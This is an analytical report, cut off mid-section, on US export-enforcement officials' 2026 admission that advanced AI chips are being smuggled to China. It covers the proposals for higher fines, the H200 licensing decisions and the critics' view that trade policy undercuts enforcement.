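# US officials' acknowledgement of AI chip smuggling and their call for tougher penalties

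## What was said at the February 2026 hearing, and the law behind it

US rules forbid companies to sell the most advanced AI chips to China without the government's permission. On 24 February 2026, David Peters, who heads enforcement of those rules at the Commerce Department, told a House subcommittee that chips are still being smuggled. He promised more cases against violators and asked Congress for heavier fines and more staff.

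Peters, lawmakers and chip companies disagree about why chips get past export controls. Peters pointed to fines too low to deter anyone. Democrats on the subcommittee pointed to the administration's conduct, including its use of export controls as a bargaining tool and its decision to let some advanced chips go to China. Chip companies say no seller can track its product through every resale. A bipartisan group of lawmakers wants technical checks on chips' locations.

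### The exchange

Peters is assistant secretary for export enforcement at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports and writes and enforces the US controls on them. Dual-use exports are products and technology with both civilian and military uses. Peters was the only witness listed in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's hearing notice, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026). The committee's South and Central Asia Subcommittee held the hearing, and its Republican chairman, Bill Huizenga, asked about smuggling into China.

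"Yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on," Peters replied, according to Alexandra Alper's report for Reuters. He called it one of his office's top enforcement priorities. The Indian news agency IANS quotes him as starting the sentence with "Simply put, yes" and adding that preventing diversion is "our bread and butter task". Diversion is a broader term than smuggling, covering any movement of a controlled item to a buyer, place or use that its licence or the rules do not allow.

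The question followed a news story from the evening before. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quoted an unnamed senior official as saying that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, the most advanced that the US chipmaker Nvidia sells. The official would not explain how DeepSeek got them, and Reuters wrote only that this could be a violation. Huizenga was less careful, saying in his opening statement, House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026), that Reuters had reported "illegally smuggled" chips. Peters's answer, as both agencies reported it, was about smuggling in general and did not confirm the DeepSeek story.

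IANS's *US vows tougher export control enforcement* (2026) slightly misquotes Peters as saying that the risks to American technology had "never been higher". Near the start of his written testimony, Peters (2026) told the subcommittee that the "stakes of this mission have never been higher", referring to the enforcement of dual-use controls. In his conclusion, he wrote that the risks to "our critical dual-use technologies have never been more serious". The article merges these two sentences. The quotation probably didn't come from his spoken remarks either, because the story is timestamped 21:55 in India on the day of the hearing, which was 11:25 a.m. in Washington, and the committee had scheduled the hearing for 2 p.m. IANS quoted the "stakes" sentence correctly a day later.

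The slip matters mainly because risks "never higher" could be read as a finding that smuggling had reached a record. Peters gave no figure for smuggling in his written testimony, and neither agency reported one from the hearing. In June 2025, when the Senate was considering his nomination, Peters (2025), a former federal prosecutor, had similarly written that export enforcement had "never been more important than it is at this moment". Officials use such language to make the case for their office, and it is little evidence of how many chips are getting through.

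### A promise and a request

The first IANS story also opened with the statement that violators "would face tougher penalties", which conflates something Peters promised with something he asked for.

Peters wrote that the committee "should expect more criminal and civil enforcement", a promise within his power to keep, and that companies should "follow the law or be prepared for the consequences". To support this, he cited recent indictments and arrests over AI chips in Texas and Florida. He also cited three civil penalties from the past year, none of them for smuggling AI chips. The largest was a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes the machines that chip factories use.

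The request needs an act of Congress, because the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018 caps the civil fine for a violation and BIS can only adjust the dollar figure each year for inflation. Peters wrote that the present financial penalties "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors", and that the administration would work with the committee on the right level. He named no level in writing. IANS reports that when the Republican congressman Keith Self pressed him at the hearing, he suggested that penalties might begin at four times the value of the unlawful transaction, or go "dramatically higher", but also warned against discouraging voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own possible violation.

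Peters also wanted more funding, which he said would pay for "more agents, more analysts, more overseas export control officers". Export control officers are BIS officials posted abroad who carry out most of the visits to confirm that an exported item is where it is supposed to be. Congress had just raised the bureau's budget, but by less than the administration wanted. With the powers he had in February 2026, Peters could bring more cases and seek the maximum penalty in each, but only Congress could raise that maximum.

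### Which chips, and what a licence is

The processors that train commercial chatbots can also have military uses. One reason for the export controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), is that AI chips may be valuable to US adversaries and to their advanced computing and military capabilities. Washington has been trying to tighten China's access to advanced semiconductors since 2018, according to the same service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. But David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time of the hearing, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that selling China some good chips takes away the incentive for Chinese firms such as Huawei to catch up.

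Three Nvidia products come up again and again in this dispute, and in February 2026 each had a different legal status.

The weakest chip is the H20, which Nvidia developed for Chinese customers to comply with earlier controls, according to the research group Epoch AI. The Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on it anyway in April 2025. This halted shipments until July, when the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume them, according to Becher in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. But Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was zero in February 2026, down from a high of 95%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China*.

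The H200 is much stronger than the H20, though both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful, and describes the H200 as well suited to both training large models and running them (inference). President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China, and BIS changed its rules to match in January. At the hearing, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, asked about sales, and Peters said his understanding was "none so far". The American conditions were holding up shipments, and Beijing had told Chinese companies to buy the chip only in "special circumstances", as Tom's Hardware reported. Exports had begun by July, when BIS's head told Congress that they were "minimal", according to Shepardson and Freifeld of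 Reuters.

Blackwell is the newer generation of chips, and the government barred its export to China. In August 2025 Trump suggested he might allow sales of a scaled-down Blackwell there, but he later reversed himself. David Feith told Congress in June 2026 that the president had clearly stated his opposition to such sales in November 2025. So if DeepSeek had Blackwells in China in February 2026, no US policy had allowed it to buy them.

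In practice, the licence separates these cases. BIS's rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), sets out which items need one, for which destinations, users and uses. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled items without a licence. An exporter applies to BIS, which consults other agencies before it decides because each brings different considerations and understanding, as Kendler (2023), then a senior official at the bureau, told Congress.

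Under a presumption of denial, reviewers refuse a license unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. The January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), moved the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from that policy to case-by-case review, in which reviewers weigh each application on its merits. One criterion for case-by-case review is a "total processing performance" of less than 21,000, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a law firm's guide to the rule. That measure multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on, so many operations on short numbers can count the same as fewer operations on long ones.

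Applicants must also meet conditions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule. The Chinese buyer must have compliance procedures that include screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product before export.

The rule relaxes the review only of exports from the United States. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), another law firm's summary, a presumption of denial still applies to exports from abroad, transfers inside China and reexports, which are shipments of an item subject to US rules from one foreign country to another. Reexports are the important route for smuggling. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged people with sending chips to Thailand and Malaysia and from there to China, and the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar*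 (2025) promptly cited the case as an argument for new legislation.

Licensed sales also need policing, because a Chinese company can lawfully buy an H200 and then divert it to a barred military user. In *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, published the same month as the hearing, the law firm Morrison Foerster warned that more licensed trade will take more resources to monitor.

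### Who enforces the rules, and with what

The Commerce and Justice Departments share enforcement of export controls. Kurland (2024), then the second-ranking official in export enforcement, told a Senate subcommittee that ECRA gave BIS regulatory, administrative and criminal enforcement authorities. Peters's part of the bureau, Export Enforcement, has one office that investigates and another that analyses leads. Export Enforcement can bring a civil case itself, with the bureau's lawyers, and settle it for a fine. It cannot put anyone in prison, so for criminal cases its agents take the evidence to the Justice Department, whose prosecutors decide whether to charge and have to prove the case in court.

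The same conduct can lead to both civil and criminal penalties. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, admitted in 2025 to 61 violations, some of them sales to an alias of a Chinese military university on the Entity List. BIS imposed a $95 million civil penalty. The company also pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) puts the combined penalties and forfeitures at $140 million. The Applied Materials settlement, by contrast, was with BIS alone, and Peters described it as a "statutory maximum", the largest civil fine the law allows for the conduct.

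The available sanctions go beyond fines. Most of those below come from *Penalties*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's own guide. Forfeiture comes from Peters's testimony, where he included it among the sums his office's cases brought in during fiscal year 2025.

| Sanction | Who imposes it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Civil fine | BIS | $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater (2025 figure) |
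| Denial of export privileges | BIS | Up to 10 years where the ground is a criminal conviction |
| Temporary denial order | Assistant secretary for export enforcement | 180 days, renewable; renewals of up to a year for a pattern of violations |
| Prison | A court, after a Justice Department prosecution | 20 years |
| Criminal fine | A court, after a Justice Department prosecution | $1 million per violation |
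| Criminal forfeiture | A court, after a Justice Department prosecution | Property connected with the crime |

Denial of export privileges is the least familiar item on the list and potentially the harshest for a real business. A denied person may not take part in any transaction subject to the EAR, and no one else may legally take part in one with them. A company that depends on American components could immediately lose its suppliers. Peters can quickly issue a temporary denial order, without first hearing from the other side, to stop a violation that is under way or about to happen. The Secretary of Commerce may also revoke the existing licences of a person convicted of certain crimes, including smuggling, conspiracy and making false statements.

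None of this needs new legislation. Peters told the subcommittee that the law was too weak to deter, but he was talking about its financial penalties, which Congress would have to change. The sanctions threaten the firm that ships the goods and, in Morrison Foerster's reading of recent cases, also freight forwarders, financial institutions and data centre operators.

### Earlier admissions

Peters was not the first official to acknowledge the problem. In December 2023, then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that Beijing was aggressively trying to evade the expanded controls and complained that BIS was badly short of money, The Washington Times (2023) reported. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS and is Peters's superior, went further in 2025 by confirming that smuggling was taking place. "It's happening," he told lawmakers, as Quartz reported that July. "It's a fact."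 He also told *TIME* that his bureau caught significant smuggling but feared it was "just the tip of the iceberg", a remark later quoted in a letter from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2026). The Justice Department had also been describing individual smuggling rings in its indictments for months.

Kessler, a more senior official than Peters, had already acknowledged the smuggling, so what had changed by February 2026 was mostly the setting. Kessler had been contradicting Nvidia, whose chief executive was then telling reporters that he saw no evidence of diversion, according to Droulers' *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (2025). Peters' plain yes was harder to dismiss because he was the head of enforcement. He spoke a day after another official of the same administration had described a named Chinese company training its model on chips that the president had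 said China could not have, and while his own bureau was preparing to license H200s. The White House had also been playing the problem down, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026), published the following month.

It was also plainer than what Peters had said earlier on a related question. In written questions to him after his nomination hearing in June 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that he had "refused to provide a clear answer" on whether Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates needed robust safeguards against passing American chips to China (Peters, 2025).

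Also new was the link Peters made between the admission and a specific change in the law. Raimondo had already asked for money, but Peters asked for a higher ceiling on fines as well, and gave the growth in diversion as the reason. On 20 March, Senator Cotton and Huizenga quoted his answer in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to support a different measure. They wanted the department to start requiring technical safeguards against diversion in advanced chips, without waiting for Congress to pass their bill on location verification.

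## The enforcement officials' case for larger fines

Peters's request for a higher maximum fine assumes that exporters can weigh the profit from an illegal sale against the risk of being caught and fined. If the fine is small compared with the profit, or the risk is slight, the fine becomes another cost of doing business. Honest companies make a similar calculation when they decide how much to spend on screening their customers.

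In his written testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Peters called for penalties that would "incentivize investment in compliance" and "impose meaningful costs on violators". He had in mind careless companies as well as smugglers. One of the civil cases he listed was a $1.5 million penalty against Exyte Management, an engineering company, for failing to prevent transfers to firms on the Entity List.

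Export Enforcement's small size strengthens the argument for larger fines. It had $87 million in fiscal year 2025 to police dual-use trade around the world, and Peters wrote that violators exploit its limited numbers by diverting more goods through more complicated international networks. Because the agency cannot investigate most violations, each case it brings needs to deter other companies. Peters wrote that his office had adapted by concentrating on the areas "likely to maximize deterrence". Larger fines make each case a stronger deterrent and, unlike hiring more agents, cost the Treasury nothing.

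He added that the office brings in far more than it costs. Its penalties, forfeitures and restitution for 2025 total about $278 million, more than three times its funding. This revenue may be a good reason to fund the office, but it is weak evidence about deterrence, because an office that deterred everyone would collect nothing.

Officials had already sought larger fines under the existing law. In June 2022 Matthew Axelrod, who held Peters's post in the Biden administration, announced that the bureau would seek higher penalties for serious violations and resolve lesser ones without a fine. He also stopped letting companies settle without admitting or denying what they had done. Axelrod (2023) later told Congress that the new policy had shaped a $300 million settlement with Seagate, a hard drive maker. Peters's complaint is that the law caps the penalties his office can seek. In the Applied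 Materials case, his office reached the legal maximum and could not have asked for more, however serious it considered the conduct.

### What the ceiling is, and what it would become

As a formula, ECRA's present ceiling on the civil fine for each violation is:

Maximum now = the greater of $374,474 and 2 × the value of the transaction

The flat sum is the $300,000 that Congress wrote into the law, adjusted for inflation. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the present figure of about $374,000 on 15 January 2025. It would normally have adjusted the figure again a year later, but Peters was still citing the same amount in February 2026, and the bureau's penalties page still listed it in August.

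Keith Self, the congressman who pressed Peters about penalties at the hearing, had introduced a bill four months earlier to raise both numbers. It is called the ECRA Penalty Increase Act, and the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5853* (2025) is barely a page long. It would change the formula to:

Proposed maximum = the greater of $1.2 million and 4 × the value of the transaction

The effect depends on the size of the shipment.

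| Value of shipment | Maximum now | Maximum under the bill | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $374,474 | $1.2 million | 3.2 times |
| $250,000 | $500,000 | $1.2 million | 2.4 times |
| $10 million | $20 million | $40 million | 2 times |

Under present law, the flat sum sets the maximum fine only for shipments worth less than about $187,000, because above that twice the shipment's value is larger. Under the bill, that threshold would be $300,000. Advanced AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, so a shipment of a dozen or two usually exceeds both thresholds. For the large shipments that most worry Congress, the bill would double the maximum fine.

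*Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025), an announcement from the Office of Congressman Keith Self, describes the flat sum as rising from $300,000 to $1.2 million, a fourfold increase. Inflation adjustments have already raised the sum above $300,000, so the actual increase would be a little over threefold.

The flat sum can still matter when a seller breaks up a large order, because the cap applies to each violation separately. A $10 million order sent in one shipment carries a maximum fine of $20 million today. If the seller splits it into 100 shipments of $100,000, and the bureau charges each as a violation, the maximum is about $37 million. The bill would raise that to $120 million. The maximum fine would therefore increase most for smugglers who send chips in small parcels to avoid attention.

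### The comparison with arms exports

Peters argued that the present ceiling is too low by comparing it with the one for weapons. He wrote that the Arms Export Control Act authorises a penalty of up to about $1.2 million per unlawful transaction, while the limit under ECRA is roughly $374,000 or twice the transaction's value. A reader could easily conclude that illegal arms exporters risk three times as much as illegal chip exporters.

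For small shipments, the maximum civil fine is higher under the arms-export law than under the dual-use law. But both laws allow a fine of twice the transaction's value where that exceeds the flat sum, and Peters mentioned this option only for dual-use exports. For arms, it appears in Section 127.10 of the State Department's arms-export regulations. The gap between the two laws therefore starts to narrow once a shipment is worth $187,000 and disappears at $600,000. For a $10 million shipment, the civil maximum is $20 million under either law.

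Self's bill would match the flat sum Peters cited for arms exports but use a multiplier twice as high, so the maximum fine for dual-use goods would exceed the one for weapons on any shipment worth more than $300,000. From $600,000 upwards, it would be exactly double. A company that illegally exported $10 million of AI servers could owe $40 million, compared with $20 million for the same value of missile parts. Someone might defend that by arguing that commercial goods are easier to resell and harder to trace, but Peters made a different argument, that dual-use penalties lag behind.

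### When a fine deters

A simple model shows what the multiplier does. It is an illustration only, and the figures for profit and risk below are invented.

Suppose a seller cares only about money and can make a profit of *g* on each dollar of goods it ships illegally. The chance that the government catches it and imposes the maximum fine is *p*, and the fine is *m* times the value of the goods. On average, then, the seller expects to lose *p* × *m* for each dollar shipped. The fine deters when

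*p* × *m* > *g*

To deter a seller, the chance of a fine times the multiplier has to exceed the profit margin. The next table gives the chance needed at different margins.

| Profit margin | Chance needed at twice the value | Chance needed at four times the value |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 25% |

If the government catches one illegal shipment in ten, a fine of twice the shipment's value deters sellers with margins below 20%. Raising the fine to four times the value deters sellers with margins below 40%, but still doesn't deter a smuggler who doubles his money.

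For small shipments, the flat maximum applies instead. On a $100,000 shipment, the current maximum fine of $374,474 is already 3.7 times the shipment's value, and the bill would raise it to 12 times. At a 50% profit margin, the probability of being fined that is needed to deter a smuggler would fall from about 13% to about 4%. Current law is therefore weakest, relative to the profit at stake, on the large shipments that matter most for training AI models.

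The same reasoning applies to the companies that Peters thinks spend too little on compliance. For example, a distributor could prevent $5 million a year of illegal resales, for which it might be liable, by screening its customers better. With a one-in-ten chance of a fine, better screening would save it an average of $1 million a year if the fine is twice the value of the resales and $2 million if it is four times. A screening programme that costs $1.5 million a year would pay for itself only under the higher penalty.

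In the model, doubling the multiplier has the same effect as doubling the chance of a fine. Raising the multiplier looks cheaper, because hiring agents or tracking chips after sale, as the proposed Chip Security Act would require, costs money. But the larger fine works as modeled only if the bureau imposes something near the maximum and the violator can pay it, and either assumption can easily fail. A shell company with an empty bank account could not pay a fine of twice the value, let alone four times. The model also leaves out prison and the loss of export privileges, which may already deter an established company more than any fine does.

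The model requires estimates of smugglers' margins and of how often the government catches them, but neither Peters's testimony nor Self's announcement includes either. Without them, nobody can say that a fine of twice the value is too little or that four times would be enough. Peters suggested four times to Self as a starting point, but that figure was already in Self's bill, so the suggestion reads more as support for the bill than as the result of a separate calculation.

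### The risk to self-disclosure

Peters had good reason to warn that heavier penalties might discourage self-disclosure. In a rule on its enforcement policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) explained that it can learn about companies' compliance practices and other potential violations from self-disclosures. The agency is short of investigators, and this information takes them little effort to obtain and makes them more likely to catch other violators.

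Extending the model shows how a higher maximum fine can discourage companies from disclosing violations. Suppose a company discovers that it has made an illegal $1 million sale. If it discloses the sale, it pays half the maximum fine. If it keeps quiet, there is a one-in-ten chance that the government finds out and imposes the full maximum. When the maximum is twice the value of the sale, disclosure costs $1 million and silence costs an average of $200,000. When the maximum is four times the value, disclosure costs $2 million and silence an average of $400,000. The extra cost of disclosure rises from $800,000 to $1.6 million, and the company will disclose only if it expects to gain at least that much in other ways, for instance by avoiding a criminal case or keeping the trust of the officials who grant its licences.

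A higher maximum fine makes disclosure less attractive unless the discount for disclosing grows too. The bureau can still set fines below the maximum. Under the 2022 policy that Axelrod described, it could already resolve less serious violations without any fine, so a higher maximum would not deter a company from reporting a clerical mistake on those terms. It could deter companies from reporting serious violations, which are the ones the bureau would most like to hear about. Self's bill changes the two penalty figures and leaves the treatment of disclosures to the bureau.

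### Progress in Congress

Self introduced the bill on 28 October 2025 with Michael McCaul, a fellow Texas Republican. In his announcement two weeks later, Self argued that violators "should pay a price that actually hurts". The bill applies only to violations committed on or after the day it becomes law, so it could not raise the fine for chips that have already reached China.

The bill has met little open opposition. The House Foreign Affairs Committee sent it to the full House by 44 votes to none on 22 April 2026, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The committee dealt with 22 measures that day, most of them on export controls, and approved one of the others by only 25 votes to 19. Senators John Kennedy, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, drew up a companion bill, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, which has the same two figures and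 also applies only to future violations.

At the same meeting, the committee also voted 44 to 0 for a bill that aims to make penalties more likely rather than larger. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8202* (2026), which the Republican Ryan Mackenzie and the Democrat Joaquin Castro introduced on 6 April, would give the government ten years from a violation to bring a case, up from five. The longer period would cover both civil cases and criminal prosecutions, according to the Office of Congressman Ryan Mackenzie's *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026), so it would also extend the time in which a smuggler risks prison.

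Extending the period for bringing a case from five years to ten could matter about as much as the fine. If, to use another invented figure, the government had a 3% chance each year of uncovering a given violation and bringing a case, its chance would be about 14% over five years and about 26% over ten. The longer period would then deter almost as many sellers as doubling the multiplier. The real gain would probably be smaller, because evidence gets harder to find over time and front companies dissolve. But investigators can easily spend much of five years following a shipment through several countries and several layers of resellers.

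Neither bill had an obvious route to a vote of its own, and their sponsors turned to the annual defence authorisation bill, to which lawmakers often attach other legislation. Self offered the penalty increase as an amendment in June 2026, and Mackenzie did the same with the ten-year period. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments the House may vote on, and its *H.R. 8800* (2026) lists Mackenzie's as "Submitted" rather than "Made in Order", so it did not get a floor vote. At least five other amendments that matched export-control bills from the April meeting were also not made in order, including one to post more export control officers abroad and one to reward whistleblowers. Self's amendment probably did not get a floor vote either.

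The House passed the defence bill on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212, after adding an unrelated elections bill, and the Senate had failed eight days earlier to agree to begin debating its own version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's text with one that only a Senate committee had approved. Neither the higher fines nor the longer limitation period appears to have become law by early December 2026. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless the two chambers first pass them or add them to other legislation.

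## The critics' case that government policy undercuts enforcement

Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee joined Republicans in voting for Self's higher fines. But fines apply only to sales that the rules forbid, and the critics complain that the Trump administration keeps loosening or suspending those rules to suit its trade talks with Beijing.

In her opening statement, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the senior Democrat at the February hearing, blamed a "self-defeating export controls policy and bureaucratic mismanagement" and did not mention fines (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). She argued that investigators waste scarce time on controls the administration imposes temporarily to gain leverage. She also said that the administration's use of "is-informed" notices, in which BIS tells a particular company that it needs a licence, makes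 it harder for officers to identify violations.

Other lawmakers have criticised the policy itself. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Elizabeth Warren accused Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, of putting profit before national security. She said one of the main questions was "why our government let him do that", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Most Republicans avoided criticising the president's chip sales in public, but Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported growing unease in private.

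The criticisms of the H200 sales and the Entity List are mostly about export policy, or what Chinese companies may lawfully buy, more than about smuggling. Smuggling is directly affected by the confusion over Chinese-owned buyers abroad and the loss of help from foreign governments.

### H200 sales

When BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review in January 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race" if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). Kamlager-Dove objected that allies would not take American warnings about Chinese AI seriously while Trump sold China "potentially hundreds of thousands" of advanced chips.

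Approvals reached that scale, but deliveries lagged far behind. Peters said in February that he knew of no sales. By May the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese firms to buy the chip, but none had received any, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Legis1 (2026) reported that by mid-July the department had approved licences worth roughly $10 billion. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the quantity shipped was still "trivial", according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

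Beijing was also limiting deliveries. In August it let in a small number of chips for ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies. Most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy, thought to be up to 100,000 per company, had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

Sales then picked up before stopping. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's Hopper generation in the quarter ending 25 October, but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason. The article also cites Reuters reports that several large Chinese companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were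 in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The larger figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each.

Two days after Kress spoke, Mast used a power in ECRA to publish the licensing records. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). These totals include chips from AMD, Nvidia's American rival. The approvals covered 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to that list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House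 panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people as saying Kessler pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was also due to face senators' questions about the sales, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026).

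The administration first required a licence for the weaker H20 in April 2025 and decided three months later to let sales resume, which fits Kamlager-Dove's description of temporary controls. It can reply that it was tougher on the chip than its predecessor, which required no licence.

The main stated reason for allowing H200 sales is David Sacks's argument that such sales weaken Chinese firms' incentive to catch up. Trump also stressed the money, writing that 25% "will be paid to the United States of America", as ArcaMax reported. The government collects it as a tariff when the chips, made in Taiwan, enter the United States on their way to China. Sacks opposed Mast's bill on export licences, endorsing a post that said the bill would handicap the president's efforts to position the country against China.

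Beijing's behaviour gives Sacks's theory some support. China restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, so it apparently also thinks buying the chips would hold back its own industry. But chips in a Hong Kong warehouse do not take sales from Huawei, and the policy has had little chance to work so far.

Shipping an H200 to China without a licence is still illegal. Licensed sales could even reduce smuggling, because a company that can buy H200s openly has less reason to buy smuggled ones, though Beijing's limits weaken that effect.

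However, the licensed trade may also be a route for smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales to Chinese companies. The committee's announcement did not name the possible fronts, and calling them "possible" is well short of alleging that chips were diverted.

### The Affiliates Rule

The Entity List names specific companies, so for years exporters could generally supply a listed company's unlisted subsidiaries without a licence. The listed company could therefore keep buying through them.

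BIS tried to stop this on 30 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule. It extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more, directly or indirectly, according to Miller & Chevalier. Stakes held by different listed parties are added together, so if one listed company owns 30% of a distributor and another owns 20%, an exporter has to treat the distributor as listed. The rule applies in the same way to companies on a separate list of military end users and to some under Treasury sanctions.

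Less than two months later, BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of trade negotiations with China. Legis1 ties the suspension to an agreement the two governments reached in Busan, South Korea. The rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), filed on 5 November, delayed its return until 10 January 2027.

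Kessler signed the notice, which gave no reason for the extension. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treated the extension as part of the truce, and Beijing's actions support that reading. On 9 November China's commerce ministry said it would suspend its export controls on 16 American organisations for another two months, and credited the latest round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported that later that month the ministry extended until 27 January its suspension of a near-ban on selling the United States products related to gallium, germanium and antimony.

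The critics are right that the rule's fate depends on the talks. The administration can fairly answer that it wrote the rule, which went further than earlier policy, and that China has held back controls of its own while the rule is suspended. But the suspension still weakens enforcement, because while it lasts, many sales to the subsidiaries of listed companies are lawful and no fine can deter them.

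The Affiliates Rule probably matters less for AI chips than for goods that most Chinese companies can buy freely but listed ones can't. An advanced chip already needs a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, whether or not the parent is on the Entity List. The rule also wouldn't cover a shell company that a smuggler registers in a friend's name, because no listed company owns it.

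### The pause in additions to the Entity List

BIS also stopped adding names to the list. By Miller & Chevalier's count, it added 82 organisations in March 2025, 32 in September, 29 in October and none in the first half of 2026. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Kessler that no Chinese company had joined the list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Meeks said Trump had turned export controls "into a bargaining chip in broader negotiations with China".

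Reuters reported in June that the Commerce Department had held off listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker ChangXin and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks. Its two sources said the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the Reuters story, adds that a committee drawn from several departments had already approved many of the listings, but the Commerce Department had not acted on them. One source said Kessler had been trying to avoid listing Chinese companies since late 2025. BIS did not answer directly, saying only that it uses many tools, including the Entity List, against bad actors.

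Kessler replied to Meeks that enforcing the existing list was important too. The administration also says it rarely makes exceptions. By its own count, it has issued 16 new licences for exports to companies on the list, compared with more than 2,100 under its predecessor. Even averaged over a four-year term, the earlier figure is more than 500 a year, so the drop is large.

Not all of this is evidence of a stricter policy, because Miller & Chevalier found that BIS had become slower at processing licence applications generally. The count also probably omits most of the H200 approvals. Tencent and Alibaba are on the Pentagon's list of military companies, which is separate from the Entity List.

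The pause affects smuggling less than its length suggests. The companies awaiting a listing reportedly make advanced semiconductors, chipmaking equipment or AI models, and as Chinese companies they already need a licence for advanced AI chips. Listing them would also cut them off from many less advanced products. BIS would do more against smuggling by listing the brokers and front companies that handle the chips, because honest distributors would then know whom to turn away.

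### Chinese-owned buyers outside China

The critics have better evidence in a dispute over Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, because here exporters could plausibly disagree about what was illegal. Since November 2023, the EAR have required a licence for advanced AI chips going to any buyer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is. For example, an exporter needs a licence to ship these chips to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, just as it does for the company's data centre in Shanghai.

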